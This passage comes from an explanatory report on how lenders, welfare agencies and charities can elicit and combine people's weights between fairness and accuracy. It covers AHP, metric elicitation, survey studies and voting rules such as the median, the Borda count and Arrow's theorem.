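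| Balanced | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | $110 | −0.01 | 0.14 |

A negative approval gap means that the lender approves younger applicants less often. Compared with the highest-profit case, the balanced case costs the lender $20 per applicant and shrinks the approval gap from 6 percentage points to 1. That is $4 for each point removed from the approval gap, but the error-rate gap widens by 3 points. Closing the error-rate gap completely would ruin the lender.

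Zhang and colleagues made up all four sets of preferences as illustrations. They tested no users, and they expected people to have trouble understanding the two gaps and rating them against profit. The table is evidence that the software can find a model to fit given weights, but not that AHP would find a person's actual weights.

### What the units decide

The policy maker compares one unit of profit with one unit of fairness, and the designers choose the units. Zhang and colleagues looked at the models that made money, whose profits ran up to $200 per applicant and whose approval gaps ran from −0.1 to 0.1. They used half of each range as the unit, which gave $100 per applicant and 10 percentage points of approval gap. Equal weights therefore value each point of gap at $10 per applicant. If the profit unit were $200, equal weights would value each point at $20 per applicant.

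A smaller profit unit can change the outcome. With a $25 unit, the balanced ratings would imply a price of $2.50 per point of gap, and the highest-profit model of the four in the table would rank first.

A careful respondent would cancel this effect by adjusting her rating. If $100 is as important to her as 10 points of gap, then $200 should be twice as important, and she would change her rating from 1 to 2. But someone who answers from a general feeling that profit and equal treatment matter about the same will give a 1 either way, so the designers' choice of unit determines the trade-off attributed to her. This is the same problem as the unstated range, but it is harder to notice because the question does mention the unit.

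The unit also limits what she can express. Because ratings stop at 9, in a single comparison she can value 10 points of gap at no more than $900, or $90 a point, and no less than about $1.10 a point. Doubling the profit unit would double both limits. The cap on ratings also prevents any criterion in the example from getting a weight above 0.82, so a policy maker who wants to put fairness first regardless of cost cannot express that.

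Zhang and colleagues note that AHP requires difficult overall comparisons. They suggest that people could instead choose between pairs of complete models, which would take more questions but probably give more reliable weights.

### Choosing between two models

The hypothetical lender can learn from two such choices which model an applicant wants, without asking her to state a number. If she prefers B to A, her *w* is above 1/3, and if she also prefers B to C, it is below 1.

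*Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues, 2019) turned this idea into a general method called metric elicitation. In its example, a doctor uses a model to diagnose cancer. She has some sense of how much worse it is to miss a cancer than to treat a healthy patient, but she may not be able to put a figure on it. People are often inaccurate when they rate a model on an absolute scale, so she only compares how often two models make each kind of mistake and says which model she prefers.

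Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo (2020), in *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation*, extended the method to fairness between groups. They assume that the person judges every model by a cost:

cost = (1 − λ) × weighted errors + λ × weighted gaps between groups

The first part adds up the different kinds of error, each with its own weight. The second part does the same for the differences in error rates between groups, but does not directly include the approval gap. The number λ (lambda) runs from 0, for someone who cares only about errors, to 1, for someone who cares only about gaps.

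The method finds λ by binary search, which means cutting the range of possible values in half again and again. The invented lender's measures can illustrate the principle, with accuracy and the approval gap in place of the two parts of the cost. Then *w* equals λ/(1 − λ), and B is the best model when λ is between 0.25 and 0.5. Take an applicant whose true λ is 0.3. Each question is whether she would give up a certain amount of accuracy for each point of gap closed:

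| Question | Points of accuracy per point of gap | Her answer | λ is then between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | No | 0 and 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.33 | Yes | 0.25 and 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.6 | No | 0.25 and 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.45 | No | 0.25 and 0.313 |
| 5 | 0.39 | Yes | 0.281 and 0.313 |
| 6 | 0.42 | Yes | 0.297 and 0.313 |
| 7 | 0.44 | No | 0.297 and 0.305 |

Seven halvings divide the range by 2<sup>7</sup>, or 128, so seven consistent answers narrow λ to a range less than 0.01 wide. Ten times the precision takes only three or four more questions. The first question is the choice between B and C, and the second is between A and B. After those two answers the lender knows B is the right model, and the other five questions matter only if the list of models changes. Those five are also the hardest to answer, since few people could say with confidence whether a point of gap is worth 0.42 or 0.44 points of accuracy.

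### How many questions, and how many mistakes

The actual procedure is slower than this. At each step, the software divides the remaining range into four equal parts and finds the ideal model for a person with each of the five weights that bound these parts. The respondent then compares neighbouring models. Her preference rises as the models approach her ideal and falls beyond it, so four comparisons show which half of the range to keep. Narrowing λ to within 0.01 takes 28 comparisons. Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues prove that the number of questions any method needs grows at the same logarithmic rate.

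λ is also only the last of three things to find. In the 2020 version, the software first elicits the weights on different errors, using models that treat all groups alike so that the gaps are zero. It then elicits the weights on the gaps, and finally λ. By the formula that Hiranandani and colleagues give, a yes-or-no decision about two groups takes about 550 comparisons at the precision they used, and more groups take more, because each pair of groups can have its own weights. With five groups there are ten pairs.

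Some of the questions are also strange. Isolating λ requires the respondent to compare two systems that judge one group by a real model and decide everyone else's cases at random. A loan applicant might reasonably refuse to prefer either.

Hiranandani and colleagues allow for wrong answers, but only when the respondent finds the two models almost equally good. Under this assumption a mistake does little harm, because it can only happen near the right answer, and the error in the final weights grows with the square root of the difference she fails to notice. The assumption doesn't cover misreading a table or clicking the wrong button. If the applicant in the example had said yes to the first question by accident, the simple search would have discarded every value below 0.5. Her later answers, all of them correct, would have pushed the estimate down to just above 0.5, and the lender would have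 picked C. With a 10% chance of a slip on each question, she would have only a 48% chance of answering all seven without one, although slips on the later questions matter much less.

Almost all the evidence that metric elicitation works comes from simulated respondents, computer programs that answer according to a known formula. In one test from the 2019 work, the method recovered eight pairs of weights to within 0.01. The 2020 test used 100 made-up sets of preferences for each combination of two to five outcomes and two to five groups, and the recovered weights were again close to the true ones. Hiranandani and colleagues then ranked 100 models on each of four real data sets. Rankings by the recovered weights matched the simulated respondents' own rankings almost perfectly, and better than rankings by standard measures such as plain accuracy. Eliciting all three parts of the cost also worked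 better than assuming some of them.

These tests confirm the mathematics, but the simulated respondents had exactly the kind of preferences that the method assumes, and a real person might not. For instance, she might think that a 12-point gap is more than twice as bad as a 6-point gap. Hiranandani, Mathur and colleagues (2022) allow for this in *Quadratic Metric Elicitation for Fairness and Beyond* by squaring the gaps, which makes a 12-point gap four times as bad as a 6-point gap. They treat the curve as a set of short straight lines, run the earlier procedure on each, and join the results. The analyst can then elicit one kind of the curved utilities that Kinney's theorem permits. However, the straight-line approximation holds only among very similar models, which people find hardest to tell apart. The tests of this version also used simulated respondents.

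*Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice* (2022) presents a website that shows the mistakes of two models as diagrams, and reports the first trial with people, in which ten participants used the site.

 

In *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, ten participants gave preferences about how serious different errors were, but not about fairness between groups. *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and Its Applications* (Hiranandani, 2021) describes the cancer-diagnosis task they were given. One question had a right answer because one model made more mistakes of both kinds, and randomly chosen comparisons tested whether the recovered weights predicted people's choices. Hiranandani found support for the idea that such choices can reveal a person's weights, but called the study preliminary.

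### Judging people instead of models

Choosing between models still requires a respondent to think in terms of error rates. Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2020) argue in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation* that people often can't explain what they mean by fairness but can recognise it in a particular case. In their framework, a person looks at two individuals and picks one of four answers: the algorithm must treat them the same, must treat the first at least as well as the second, must treat the second at least as well as the first, or may treat them differently. The software then looks for the most accurate model that satisfies these judgements.

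They tried a simpler version with 43 undergraduates and the COMPAS records from Broward County. Each student saw 50 random pairs of defendants and said only whether the two should receive equal treatment. One pair was a 25-year-old white man with six prior offences and a 29-year-old Black man with ten, both facing felony charges. The students saw age, sex, race and criminal history, but not whether the defendant later re-offended. They could ignore race, or discount the records of groups they thought the police watched too closely.

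Applying some students' views reduced accuracy much more than applying others'. The best model without any fairness judgements was wrong about 32% of the time, and guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. For some students, the software could make treatment much more equal with hardly any extra error, while for others, every step towards equality reduced accuracy as much as mixing in random guesses. Accuracy generally fell more for students who marked more pairs as equal, but error rates still varied by nearly 8 points among students who marked about 16 pairs.

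This method requires the least technical knowledge of people, and it lets them define fairness in ways that no standard metric captures. However, it does not produce a weight. The software needs a limit on how far the predictions for an "equal" pair may differ, and Jung and colleagues varied that limit themselves to draw each student's curve of error against unfairness. The students never said how many extra wrong predictions they would accept to have their "equal" pairs treated equally. Someone still has to choose a point on each student's curve, and the student could do this herself if an analyst showed it to her.

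Jung and colleagues stress that COMPAS does not affect the students, so the students' answers are no basis for changing it. They suggest inmates as more suitable respondents.

### Asking only what the decision needs

The seven-question search continued long after the lender could have chosen B. Robust active preference elicitation, a method that Phebe Vayanos and others introduced in 2020, aims to avoid such unnecessary questions. The software tracks every set of weights that fits the person's answers so far, allowing for some inconsistency. It rates each option by how good it would be for her under whichever of those weights are least favourable to that option, then looks for the option with the highest rating. It chooses each question to raise that worst-case rating as much as possible, whichever answer she gives.

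In *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023) tested the method on the question of which COVID-19 patients should get scarce critical-care beds, using people recruited through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. Johnston and colleagues used British data from April to July 2020 to simulate 25 policies that ranked patients by age and waiting time. Respondents saw the expected life-years saved, the overall survival rate, and the chances of survival and of getting a bed in each of six age groups. The software also used two measures of inequality between the age groups, for 16 features in all.

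Each person answered ten questions that the robust method had chosen and ten random ones, with three short puzzles between the two sets to clear their memory. About half of the group started with the random questions. The software used the same rule to work out one recommended policy from each set of answers. In the twenty-first question, each person chose between the two recommendations.

Johnston and colleagues recruited 250 people and kept 193 after removing repeat attempts, bot-like answers and people who answered too quickly. In the final question, 38 people had no preference. Of the other 155, 94 chose the policy from the robust questions and 61 chose the one from the random questions. They report this as a 21% advantage (the difference of 33 people divided by 155). A difference this large would be unlikely if people were choosing at random.

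So choosing the questions carefully helped real people as well as simulated ones, though about two in five of those with a preference chose the other policy. Johnston and colleagues acknowledge that the result doesn't show that either recommendation was a person's favourite among the 25. The respondents took 6.5 minutes on average, which leaves under 20 seconds for each comparison of two policies on 14 outcomes, so many probably looked at only a few of the figures. About half said they worked in healthcare, and the rest had to imagine that they did.

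### Effort, reliability and assumptions

| Method | What the person does | Evidence from people | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct weighting | Scores each criterion once | Poor reliability on repetition | Importance has a meaning without ranges |
| Swing weighting | Rates each improvement once | None discussed above | She adjusts her ratings when the ranges change |
| AHP | Rates every pair of criteria | None in Zhang and colleagues' example | She can judge ratios, and none exceeds 9 |
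| Metric elicitation | Makes 28 comparisons for λ, about 550 for everything | Ten people, on error costs only | Her preferences fit the formula, and she errs only on close calls |
| Pairs of individuals | Judges 50 pairs | 43 students | She can recognise fair treatment from a short record |
| Robust elicitation | Makes ten comparisons | 193 people, better than random questions | She adds up the listed outcomes with fixed weights |

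AHP needs three ratings for three criteria, but it would need 120 for the 16 features in the COVID-19 test. The robust method needed only ten comparisons because it doesn't require finding all 16 weights. But its answers suit one list of options, so if the hospital drew up new policies, the remaining uncertainty about a person's weights might matter again. Weights from metric elicitation are easier to reuse. Hiranandani and colleagues point out that these weights can carry over to other data and models, as long as the person thinks the same trade-offs apply.

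It is harder to say which method is most reliable. A good argument for pairwise choices is that picking between two options is easier than saying that one thing is 4.5 times as important as another. But Johnston and colleagues compared two ways of choosing pairwise questions, so their result doesn't show whether pairwise questions are more reliable than ratings. A consistency check doesn't show this either, because a person can give consistent answers to a question she has misunderstood. Two better tests are to hold back some of her choices and see whether weights estimated from the rest predict them, as in the cancer-diagnosis pilot, and to repeat the questions a few weeks later. Both tests matter more if she forms her weights while answering, because the wording and order of the questions could then partly determine the result.

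An operator can also check a person's weight by showing her which model it selects. If an applicant's answers give a *w* of 0.43, which selects B, the lender can show her B alongside A and C and ask whether she would prefer either of the others. If she would, either the number is wrong or a weighted sum is a poor description of what she wants. With only three models, the lender could skip the weights and let her pick. The lender needs weights when there are too many models for her to read through, or when it will have to choose among models that nobody has built yet.

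## What do people say when they are asked?

Researchers have asked several thousand people about fairness in algorithmic decisions, but few of the answers specify a weight between fairness and accuracy. Many surveys ask which groups deserve protection or how large a gap between groups is tolerable, without saying what would have to be given up to make the gap smaller. When researchers do name a sacrifice, the answers depend heavily on what it is and on the wording of the question.

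### What people want to protect

Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026), in *I think this is fair*, asked 30 people without AI training to take on an expert's task of checking a credit-rating model for fairness. The model used the German Credit records, which describe each applicant by 20 characteristics. In sessions of nearly two hours, participants chose the characteristics on which the model should not discriminate, picked a fairness metric for each, and set the largest deviation from perfect fairness they would accept. The researchers analysed 26 participants' answers. The other four wanted to judge the model by whether it used the right information about ability to repay, not by its results for different groups.

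Experts who work with these records usually check age, sex and foreign-worker status. The participants chose an average of six characteristics each, and together they chose 19 of the 20. They chose sex and foreign-worker status 21 times each and age 20 times, but 15 also chose whether the applicant had given a telephone number, and 12 chose the number of dependents.

Nobody chose demographic parity, the metric behind the invented lender's approval gap. The most common choice, with 31 of 128, was counterfactual fairness, which requires that a person's result stay the same if only one characteristic changes. In another 28 cases participants designed their own metric, usually by combining existing ones. Twenty of the 26 participants used different metrics for different characteristics. An applicant who does this has more than one *w* for "fairness", perhaps one for sex and another for dependents,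 each with its own metric.

The participants were also strict. For the most common pairings of characteristic and metric, they accepted an average deviation of between 3% and 6%, while experts often allow 10% or 20%. The percentages are not fully comparable, since a 5% deviation in counterfactual fairness means that one applicant in twenty would get a different result, which is not the same as a 5-point gap between groups. More importantly, participants were asked how much unfairness they could accept, but were not told how many more wrong predictions a 3% limit would cause. Someone who says 3% might accept 9% after learning this, so these thresholds are better evidence of how much fairness people hope for than of how much accuracy they would give up to get it.

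After choosing metrics, participants heard that metrics can conflict and could then re-rank their concerns. Ten of the 26 did, and most of them moved a single characteristic, usually within their top three. The sample was young and well educated, and 16 of the 30 recruits had never applied for a loan, so those 16 counted as "affected people" mainly because they might apply one day.

In a follow-up study, *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (Luo, Ghanta and colleagues, 2026), 18 people wrote a total of 47 criteria of their own for the same kind of model. Eighteen of the criteria concerned how the model reaches its decisions, and ten of those banned certain information, such as sex or a telephone number. One participant allowed sex and age as inputs but required that they have no influence and that credit history count the most. Most thresholds again fell between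 0% and 20%, but two participants rejected a fixed cut-off because they thought the acceptable level depended on circumstances.

A ban on an input does not specify how large a gap is acceptable, so it cannot be placed on the lender's frontier. It may widen the gap or hurt the people it is meant to help, as hiding race did in the diabetes example. Three participants gave as their fairness criterion the share of all good borrowers whom the model wrongly marks as bad, which most researchers would call a measure of accuracy.

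Burda and van Otterloo (2026) found similar preferences in *Fairness trade-offs in hiring*, a survey that presented 51 people with 12 statements expressing six definitions of fairness in plain language. Respondents broadly supported leaving sensitive attributes out of the decision and making error rates equal across groups. They disagreed about demographic parity when the groups differ in how many members are qualified. The two popular demands can conflict, because the most direct way to equalise error rates is to set a different cut-off for each group, which uses the attribute that respondents want left out. People who rate statements one at a time can agree with both demands without having to choose between them.

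### Fairness with a price attached

In *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) surveyed 777 Americans about mortgages, hiring, health insurance and prison sentences. They had part of the sample choose one of four systems that traded fairness against accuracy. The systems ranged from one that "strongly favors brunettes" but is otherwise correct to one that favours nobody but is "highly incorrect". Between 68% of respondents (for hiring) and 80% (for prison sentences) chose one of the two more accurate systems. The most biased system was the most popular in all four scenarios.

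This looks like a low weight on fairness, but the wording makes it hard to say how low. Most people don't associate brunettes with discrimination, either for or against them. Bosri and colleagues wrote "favors" instead of a harsher word so that respondents would feel less pressure to give the socially acceptable answer. "Highly incorrect" was not defined by a number, and a person could reasonably refuse to let a highly incorrect system set prison sentences whatever its other merits. Respondents could not say that they had no preference, because the researchers had removed that option after a pilot. In their written comments, some participants also treated a biased result as an inaccurate one, so a system described as strongly biased but otherwise correct would seem odd to them.

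The weight respondents gave to fairness also depended on what they had to give up for it. When avoiding bias meant a risk that an employee could discover whose sensitive data had trained the system, 76% chose fairness over privacy for hiring and 63% did for prison sentences, but 60% chose privacy for mortgages.

Koenecke, Giannella and colleagues (2023) put numbers on the trade-off in *Popular Support for Balancing Equity and Efficiency in Resource Allocation*. They worked with GetCalFresh, a website that helps Californians apply for SNAP, the federal food-aid programme, and finds many applicants through Google advertisements. Spanish speakers cost more to reach, so the trade-off here is between fairness and total applications, not predictive accuracy. One set of advertising trials in San Diego suggested that spending a day's budget entirely on English advertisements would bring in about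 39 applicants, 3 of them Spanish speakers. Spending it all on Spanish advertisements would bring in 20, 13 of them Spanish speakers. About 23% of the county's poor adults mainly speak Spanish, and matching that share would mean roughly 31 applicants, 7 of them Spanish speakers.

Koenecke and colleagues asked 1,532 Democrats and Republicans to compare every pair among six ways of dividing the budget. Some respondents saw costs based on the real campaigns, and others saw invented ones. Among those who saw the realistic costs, 26% to 27% of Democrats and 46% to 48% of Republicans preferred the division that brought in the most applicants, after the sample was adjusted to match the American population. The rest would give up some applicants to reach more Spanish speakers.

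The same people then answered a simpler question about whether they would rather help one Spanish-speaking applicant or several English-speaking ones (three or six, depending on the group). Most Democrats and most Republicans now chose the English speakers.

The reversal makes sense if people want a balance. The six options lie on a straight line, so someone who gives every Spanish-speaking applicant the same fixed value relative to an English-speaking one would always pick one end. Many respondents picked a point in the middle. They apparently cared more about going from 3 Spanish-speaking applicants to 7 than from 9 to 13, and a one-person question cannot detect this kind of diminishing value. The size of the trade-off may have mattered too. In the San Diego figures above, each additional Spanish-speaking applicant means about three fewer English-speaking ones, but the matching one-person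 question used six.

After the research, GetCalFresh shifted its advertising budget so that Spanish speakers' share of applicants roughly matches their share of the poor. An analyst who had asked only the one-person question would probably have told it to maximise applications. Kinney says he hopes to test whether real judgements of accuracy and fairness fit his weighted sum. These answers suggest that a sum with curved utilities might fit, and that one trading off raw numbers at a constant rate would fit badly.

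Some respondents voted for the most applicants for reasons other than efficiency. When Koenecke and colleagues reversed the costs, so that English speakers were the more expensive group to reach, Republicans were still the group most likely to want as many English-speaking applicants as possible. Support for fairness also depended on the setting. Only 12% of the Republicans and 56% of the Democrats supported affirmative action in the workplace, far fewer than were willing to give up some SNAP applicants for fairness. The survey was in English and did not specifically recruit SNAP recipients, and some respondents may have chosen what they thought the researchers wanted.

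### Faster decisions and wrongful refusals

*Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) provides the best comparison between affected people and everyone else. Its three experiments asked participants to trade speed against accuracy in welfare decisions. An AI program would decide claims sooner than public servants, but would wrongly reject more people who were entitled to the benefit. The experiments did not ask about fairness between groups, so they can't be used to set a weight for the invented lender, but they do show how far people subject to a system differ from people who are not.

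In the first two experiments, participants saw one combination at a time, such as a decision one week sooner with 5% more false rejections. They answered on a scale from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI program). In the third, they chose between two AI programs.

| | US, February 2022 | UK, September 2022 | US, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 987, about 20% claimants | 1,462, 48% claimants | 800, 50% claimants |
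| Choice | Public servant or AI, 36 combinations | Public servant or AI, 20 combinations | Two AI programs, 30 pairs |
| Usual wait | 8 weeks | 4 weeks | 40 working days |
| Extra false rejections that offset faster decisions | 2.4% per week saved | 5% per week saved | 0.2% per 1% cut in the wait |
| Claimants compared with non-claimants | 5.9 points less willing to use AI | 5.7 points less willing to use AI | Accepted 0.2% per 1% cut, against 0.3% |
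| Non-claimants' error about claimants | Overestimated willingness by 6.4 points | Overestimated willingness by 4.2 points | Overestimated the importance of both speed and accuracy |

For each 1% cut in the wait, British and American participants both accepted about 0.2% more false rejections, the same as in the third experiment. The British seem to have valued a week twice as highly as the Americans did, but a week is a quarter of the British wait and an eighth of the American one. The agreement across two countries, almost three years and two question formats suggests that people were not answering at random. It also suggests that they judged speed as a share of the usual wait, so if a government quoted a different usual wait, people might accept a different number of false rejections to save the same week.

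The gaps of 5.9 and 5.7 points show that claimants were on average less willing to let the AI program decide, whatever the terms. They are not differences in how much accuracy people would trade for speed. The third experiment comes closer to measuring weights, since both options were AI programs. In it, claimants gave speed about half as much weight as non-claimants did, and accuracy 9% less. So claimants were not more worried than others about wrongful rejections. Dong and colleagues suggest that claimants may care about other things that non-claimants fail to recognise.

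The gap of about 6 points on a 100-point scale between claimants and non-claimants is small compared with the differences between individuals. When the AI program matched public servants on speed and errors, British answers had a standard deviation of 28.7 points, about five times the gap. Many claimants must therefore have been keener on AI than the typical non-claimant. In the American survey, however, the gap reached about 13 points when the AI saved little time and made few extra errors, which is the kind of change a cautious government is likely to propose.

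### Can other people answer for claimants?

Dong and colleagues asked about half of the participants to answer from the other group's point of view, then compared these predictions with that group's own answers. American non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to use AI by 6.4 points. The two groups differed by 5.9 points, so non-claimants had in effect predicted that claimants would feel the same way they did.

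In Britain, participants who took the other group's view earned an extra 3 pence for each answer within 5 points of that group's average. Non-claimants still overestimated by 4.2 points, so they detected only about a quarter of the 5.7-point difference. Those who had claimed other benefits, knew current claimants or expected to claim soon were not measurably better at estimating. A larger bonus might have made people try harder, but effort doesn't help much if they have no idea which way to adjust.

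British claimants did better, guessing non-claimants' answers only 0.9 points too low on average, which could be chance. The difference between the groups was less clear in America, where claimants guessed 4.8 points too low in the first experiment. In the third, both groups misjudged how much the other cared about accuracy, but only non-claimants also clearly misjudged how much the other group cared about speed.

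These results show the risk of using the general public as a stand-in for claimants. If a fifth of a representative sample are claimants and they score 5.9 points lower than everyone else, the overall average will be 4.7 points above the claimants' average and only 1.2 points below that of the rest. Recruiting more people makes the overall average more precise but no closer to what claimants think. In the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025), a public summary of the experiments, Dong warns policy-makers against assuming that average opinion represents everyone involved. Researchers can avoid this problem at little cost by recruiting enough claimants to report their answers separately, though that doesn't settle how much those answers should count.

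Asking well-meaning outsiders what claimants would want does not solve the problem either, since non-claimants failed to predict this in the experiments. The experiments did not test officials, but an official who has never claimed a benefit may make the same mistake, and the British result gives no reason to think that merely knowing some claimants prevents it. Officials who have handled claims for years might learn more than people who only know a claimant, or they might mostly learn about the cases that go wrong. A welfare office could test this by having its staff predict claimants' answers before it sees the real ones.

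### Would they say the same next week?

Each person in the lending, advertising and welfare studies answered questions on only one occasion. If an applicant would give a different *w* a week later, a precise estimate of today's *w* is less useful than it appears. The best evidence on whether answers change in this way comes from a different moral choice: which of two patients should get the only available kidney.

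*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) asked 112 people to make such choices in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and repeated some of the cases with the layout shuffled. People departed from their usual answer 10% to 18% of the time in controversial cases, but hardly ever in cases where almost everyone agreed. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) then followed 404 people through three to five sessions and found that they departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, more often in cases that involved more trade-offs.

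Keswani and colleagues also worked out how much each person relied on features such as waiting time or number of dependents in each session. About 150 people were unstable in both respects, and the importance they gave to the features kept shifting. Computer models trained on some of these people's choices were up to 16 percentage points less accurate at predicting their other choices than models of the most stable participants. Other people gradually relied more on the one feature that mattered most to them. They may have been getting tired or finding out what they thought. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that we can't tell which from the choices alone. An operator should want to ignore the effects of tiredness but respect a considered change of mind.

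*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) reports interviews about the same kind of decision. Four participants changed their minds about whether a feature was relevant while explaining their reasons, two of them when the interviewer asked why dependents should matter. They were still forming their views as they spoke, so a survey that recorded only their first answers would have missed the change.

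A stated weight probably reflects a person's convictions, what they make up on the spot and how the question is put, in proportions that vary from person to person. Broad judgements seem to be more settled than exact numbers. Almost nobody wavered on the easy kidney cases, and claimants were less favourable towards AI than non-claimants in both countries. Drift in the exact number matters to the invented lender only if it changes which model an applicant wants, as it would for someone whose choice switches between B and C as their *w* moves between 0.9 and 1.1. The lender could identify such applicants by asking the question twice, in two different forms. The kidney studies are only a rough guide to how common they are, since comparing two patients is a different task from comparing two error rates.

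### Refusing the trade

Some people object to algorithms making these decisions at all. When the British participants considered an AI program exactly as fast and accurate as public servants, their average answer was 45.4, slightly in favor of the public servants. Telling some participants that a person could appeal to a human official did not detectably change their preferences. In the survey by Bosri and colleagues, 76% found it acceptable for a human to assess job applicants, compared with 44% for an automated system. For mortgages the figures were 73% and 46%, but for health insurance they were nearly equal. One participant wrote that "any final decision made by a machine is a bad decision."

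No value of *w* can represent that view, because the lender's score only compares algorithms with one another. Nor can any value represent the view of the borrowers who wanted to ban certain information outright. A questionnaire with no place for such objections misrecords them. In the third welfare experiment, a claimant who wanted a public servant still had to choose between two AI programs, and her choice was then counted as evidence of how she weighs speed against accuracy. Adding a "neither" option, and asking those who pick it for their reasons, would keep researchers from mistaking a refusal for a preference between speed and accuracy.

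## How can many people's weights be combined?

Suppose the invented lender asks three people for their weights. Two of them have a *w* of 0.1, so they would give up a tenth of a point of accuracy to narrow the approval gap by one point. The third has a *w* of 3. Choosing alone, each of the first two would pick model A (82% accurate, with a gap of 12 points), and the third would pick C (76% and 2 points). The lender can use only one model, and three ordinary ways of combining the answers each lead to a different one.

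The median, or middle value, is 0.1, which selects A. The mean is about 1.07, which selects C. The lender could also write each person's view as two weights that sum to one. The first two people then have 0.91 on accuracy and 0.09 on the gap, and the third has 0.25 and 0.75. The averages are 0.69 and 0.31, so *w* is about 0.45. That selects B (80% and 6 points), which was nobody's first choice.

### Comparing how much people care

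The three rules differ in how they compare one person's strength of feeling with another's. The third person's *w* of 3 measures how she trades accuracy against fairness, but it doesn't show whether she cares more than the other two about which model the lender uses. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't settle this either, because it doesn't specify how much each member of a group counts.

Taking the plain mean treats a point of accuracy as equally valuable to everyone. On that assumption, replacing A with C is a gain worth 24 points of accuracy to the third person and a loss worth only 5 to each of the others. But the lender could just as well treat a point of gap as equally valuable to everyone. A point of accuracy is worth 10 points of gap to each of the first two people and a third of a point to the third person. The mean is then 6.8, equivalent to a *w* of 0.15, and A ranks first, even though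 nobody's views have changed.

Scaling the weights to sum to one gives each person the same total to divide between accuracy and the gap. This limits how much one extreme answer can affect the result, but the result then depends on the units. If the lender measured the gap in tens of points, the same calculation would give a *w* of 0.19 per point, and A would replace B.

The median has neither problem, because the same person stays in the middle whatever the units. However, it does not reflect how strongly people feel at all, so it would select A even if the third person's *w* were 300.

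Groups that use the Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP), the method based on rating pairs of criteria, usually combine their ratings with a geometric mean. They multiply the ratings and take the square root for two people, the cube root for three, and so on. An ordinary mean can give contradictory results. If one person says accuracy matters nine times as much as fairness and another says the reverse, the ordinary mean makes each criterion 4.6 times as important as the other. The geometric mean is 1 in both directions. For the lender's three people, it gives a *w* of 0.31, just under the 1/3 at which B would overtake A.

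The American organ-transplant network used AHP to help set the weights in a new scoring system, which now allocates donor lungs (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026, *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*). Anyone could take part, and participants compared patient attributes such as blood type and distance from the donor.

| Rule | Combined *w* | Model | What it treats as equal across people |
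|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.1 | A | Each person's place in the order |
| Geometric mean | 0.31 | A | The same proportional change in *w* |
| Mean of scaled weights | 0.45 | B | The total weight on accuracy and the gap |
| Plain mean | 1.07 | C | The value of a point of accuracy |

### When a majority vote works

The lender could skip the arithmetic and hold votes between pairs of models. A would beat both B and C by two votes to one, which agrees with the median. The reason lies in how people rank models on a line from the most accurate to the fairest. A person's preferences are single-peaked if they have a favourite on this line and like other models less the further those models are from it in either direction. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that if everyone's preferences are single-peaked, the middle person's favourite beats every other option in a majority vote.

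People who disagree only about *w* may not have single-peaked preferences. When model B had 78% accuracy and a gap of 9 points, a person with a *w* of 0.6 ranked it below both A and C. Majority voting still works, because for any two models, everyone with a *w* below some value prefers the more accurate one and everyone above it prefers the fairer one. The person with the middle *w* is therefore always on the winning side.

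Majority voting can break down when people care about different measures. Suppose three people judge three new models, X, Y and Z, and each looks at only one measure:

| What the person cares about | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | X | Z | Y |
| Approval gap | Y | X | Z |
| Error-rate gap | Z | Y | X |

X beats Z by two votes to one, Z beats Y, and Y beats X. No model beats both of the others, and if the lender held the votes one after another, their order would decide the result. This could easily happen, since most participants in the credit-rating study wanted different metrics for different characteristics.

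The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem goes beyond majority voting. With three or more options, no rule for combining people's rankings into a consistent group ranking can satisfy four conditions at once. The rule must work for any set of rankings, and it must put one option above another if everybody does. Its ranking of two options must depend only on how people rank those two, and it must not let any one person always get their way.

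Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to a choice between two models. It also doesn't apply when people disagree only about *w*, because the rule then doesn't have to work for every possible set of rankings, or to the averages above, which use more information than rankings. But Amartya Sen later showed that measuring how strongly each person feels doesn't avoid the problem unless those strengths can be compared between people. The averages avoid it only because somebody has decided how to compare one person's strength of feeling with another's.

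### Borda votes at a food charity

The Borda count uses only rankings. With three models, each person's first choice gets two points, the second gets one and the last gets none. The lender's three people give A four points, B three and C two, so A wins. An engineer could then add two slightly worse copies of B, which nobody would choose over B. With five models, a first choice gets four points, and B wins with nine points to A's eight. The Borda count breaks Arrow's condition about pairs, and whoever draws up the list of models can affect the winner.

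Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, used the Borda count to design an algorithm for 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh. Shops and caterers offer it surplus food, its dispatchers choose an organisation to receive each donation, and volunteers drive the food there. A dispatcher handled more than 100 donations on a busy day. Dispatchers often chose whichever organisation was convenient, and 20% of the recipient organisations got 70% of the donations. The trade-off was between need and driving distance, and no prediction was involved, but it raised the same problem of combining different people's weights.

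Over a year, Lee and colleagues worked with 23 participants: three members of the charity's staff, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting a couple as one) and six donors. Each compared 40 to 50 random pairs of organisations that differed on factors such as travel time, poverty in the area and weeks since the last donation. Software turned each participant's answers into a model that scored organisations by a weighted sum. Fifteen participants also wrote their own scoring rules, and ten of them preferred the model built from their comparisons.

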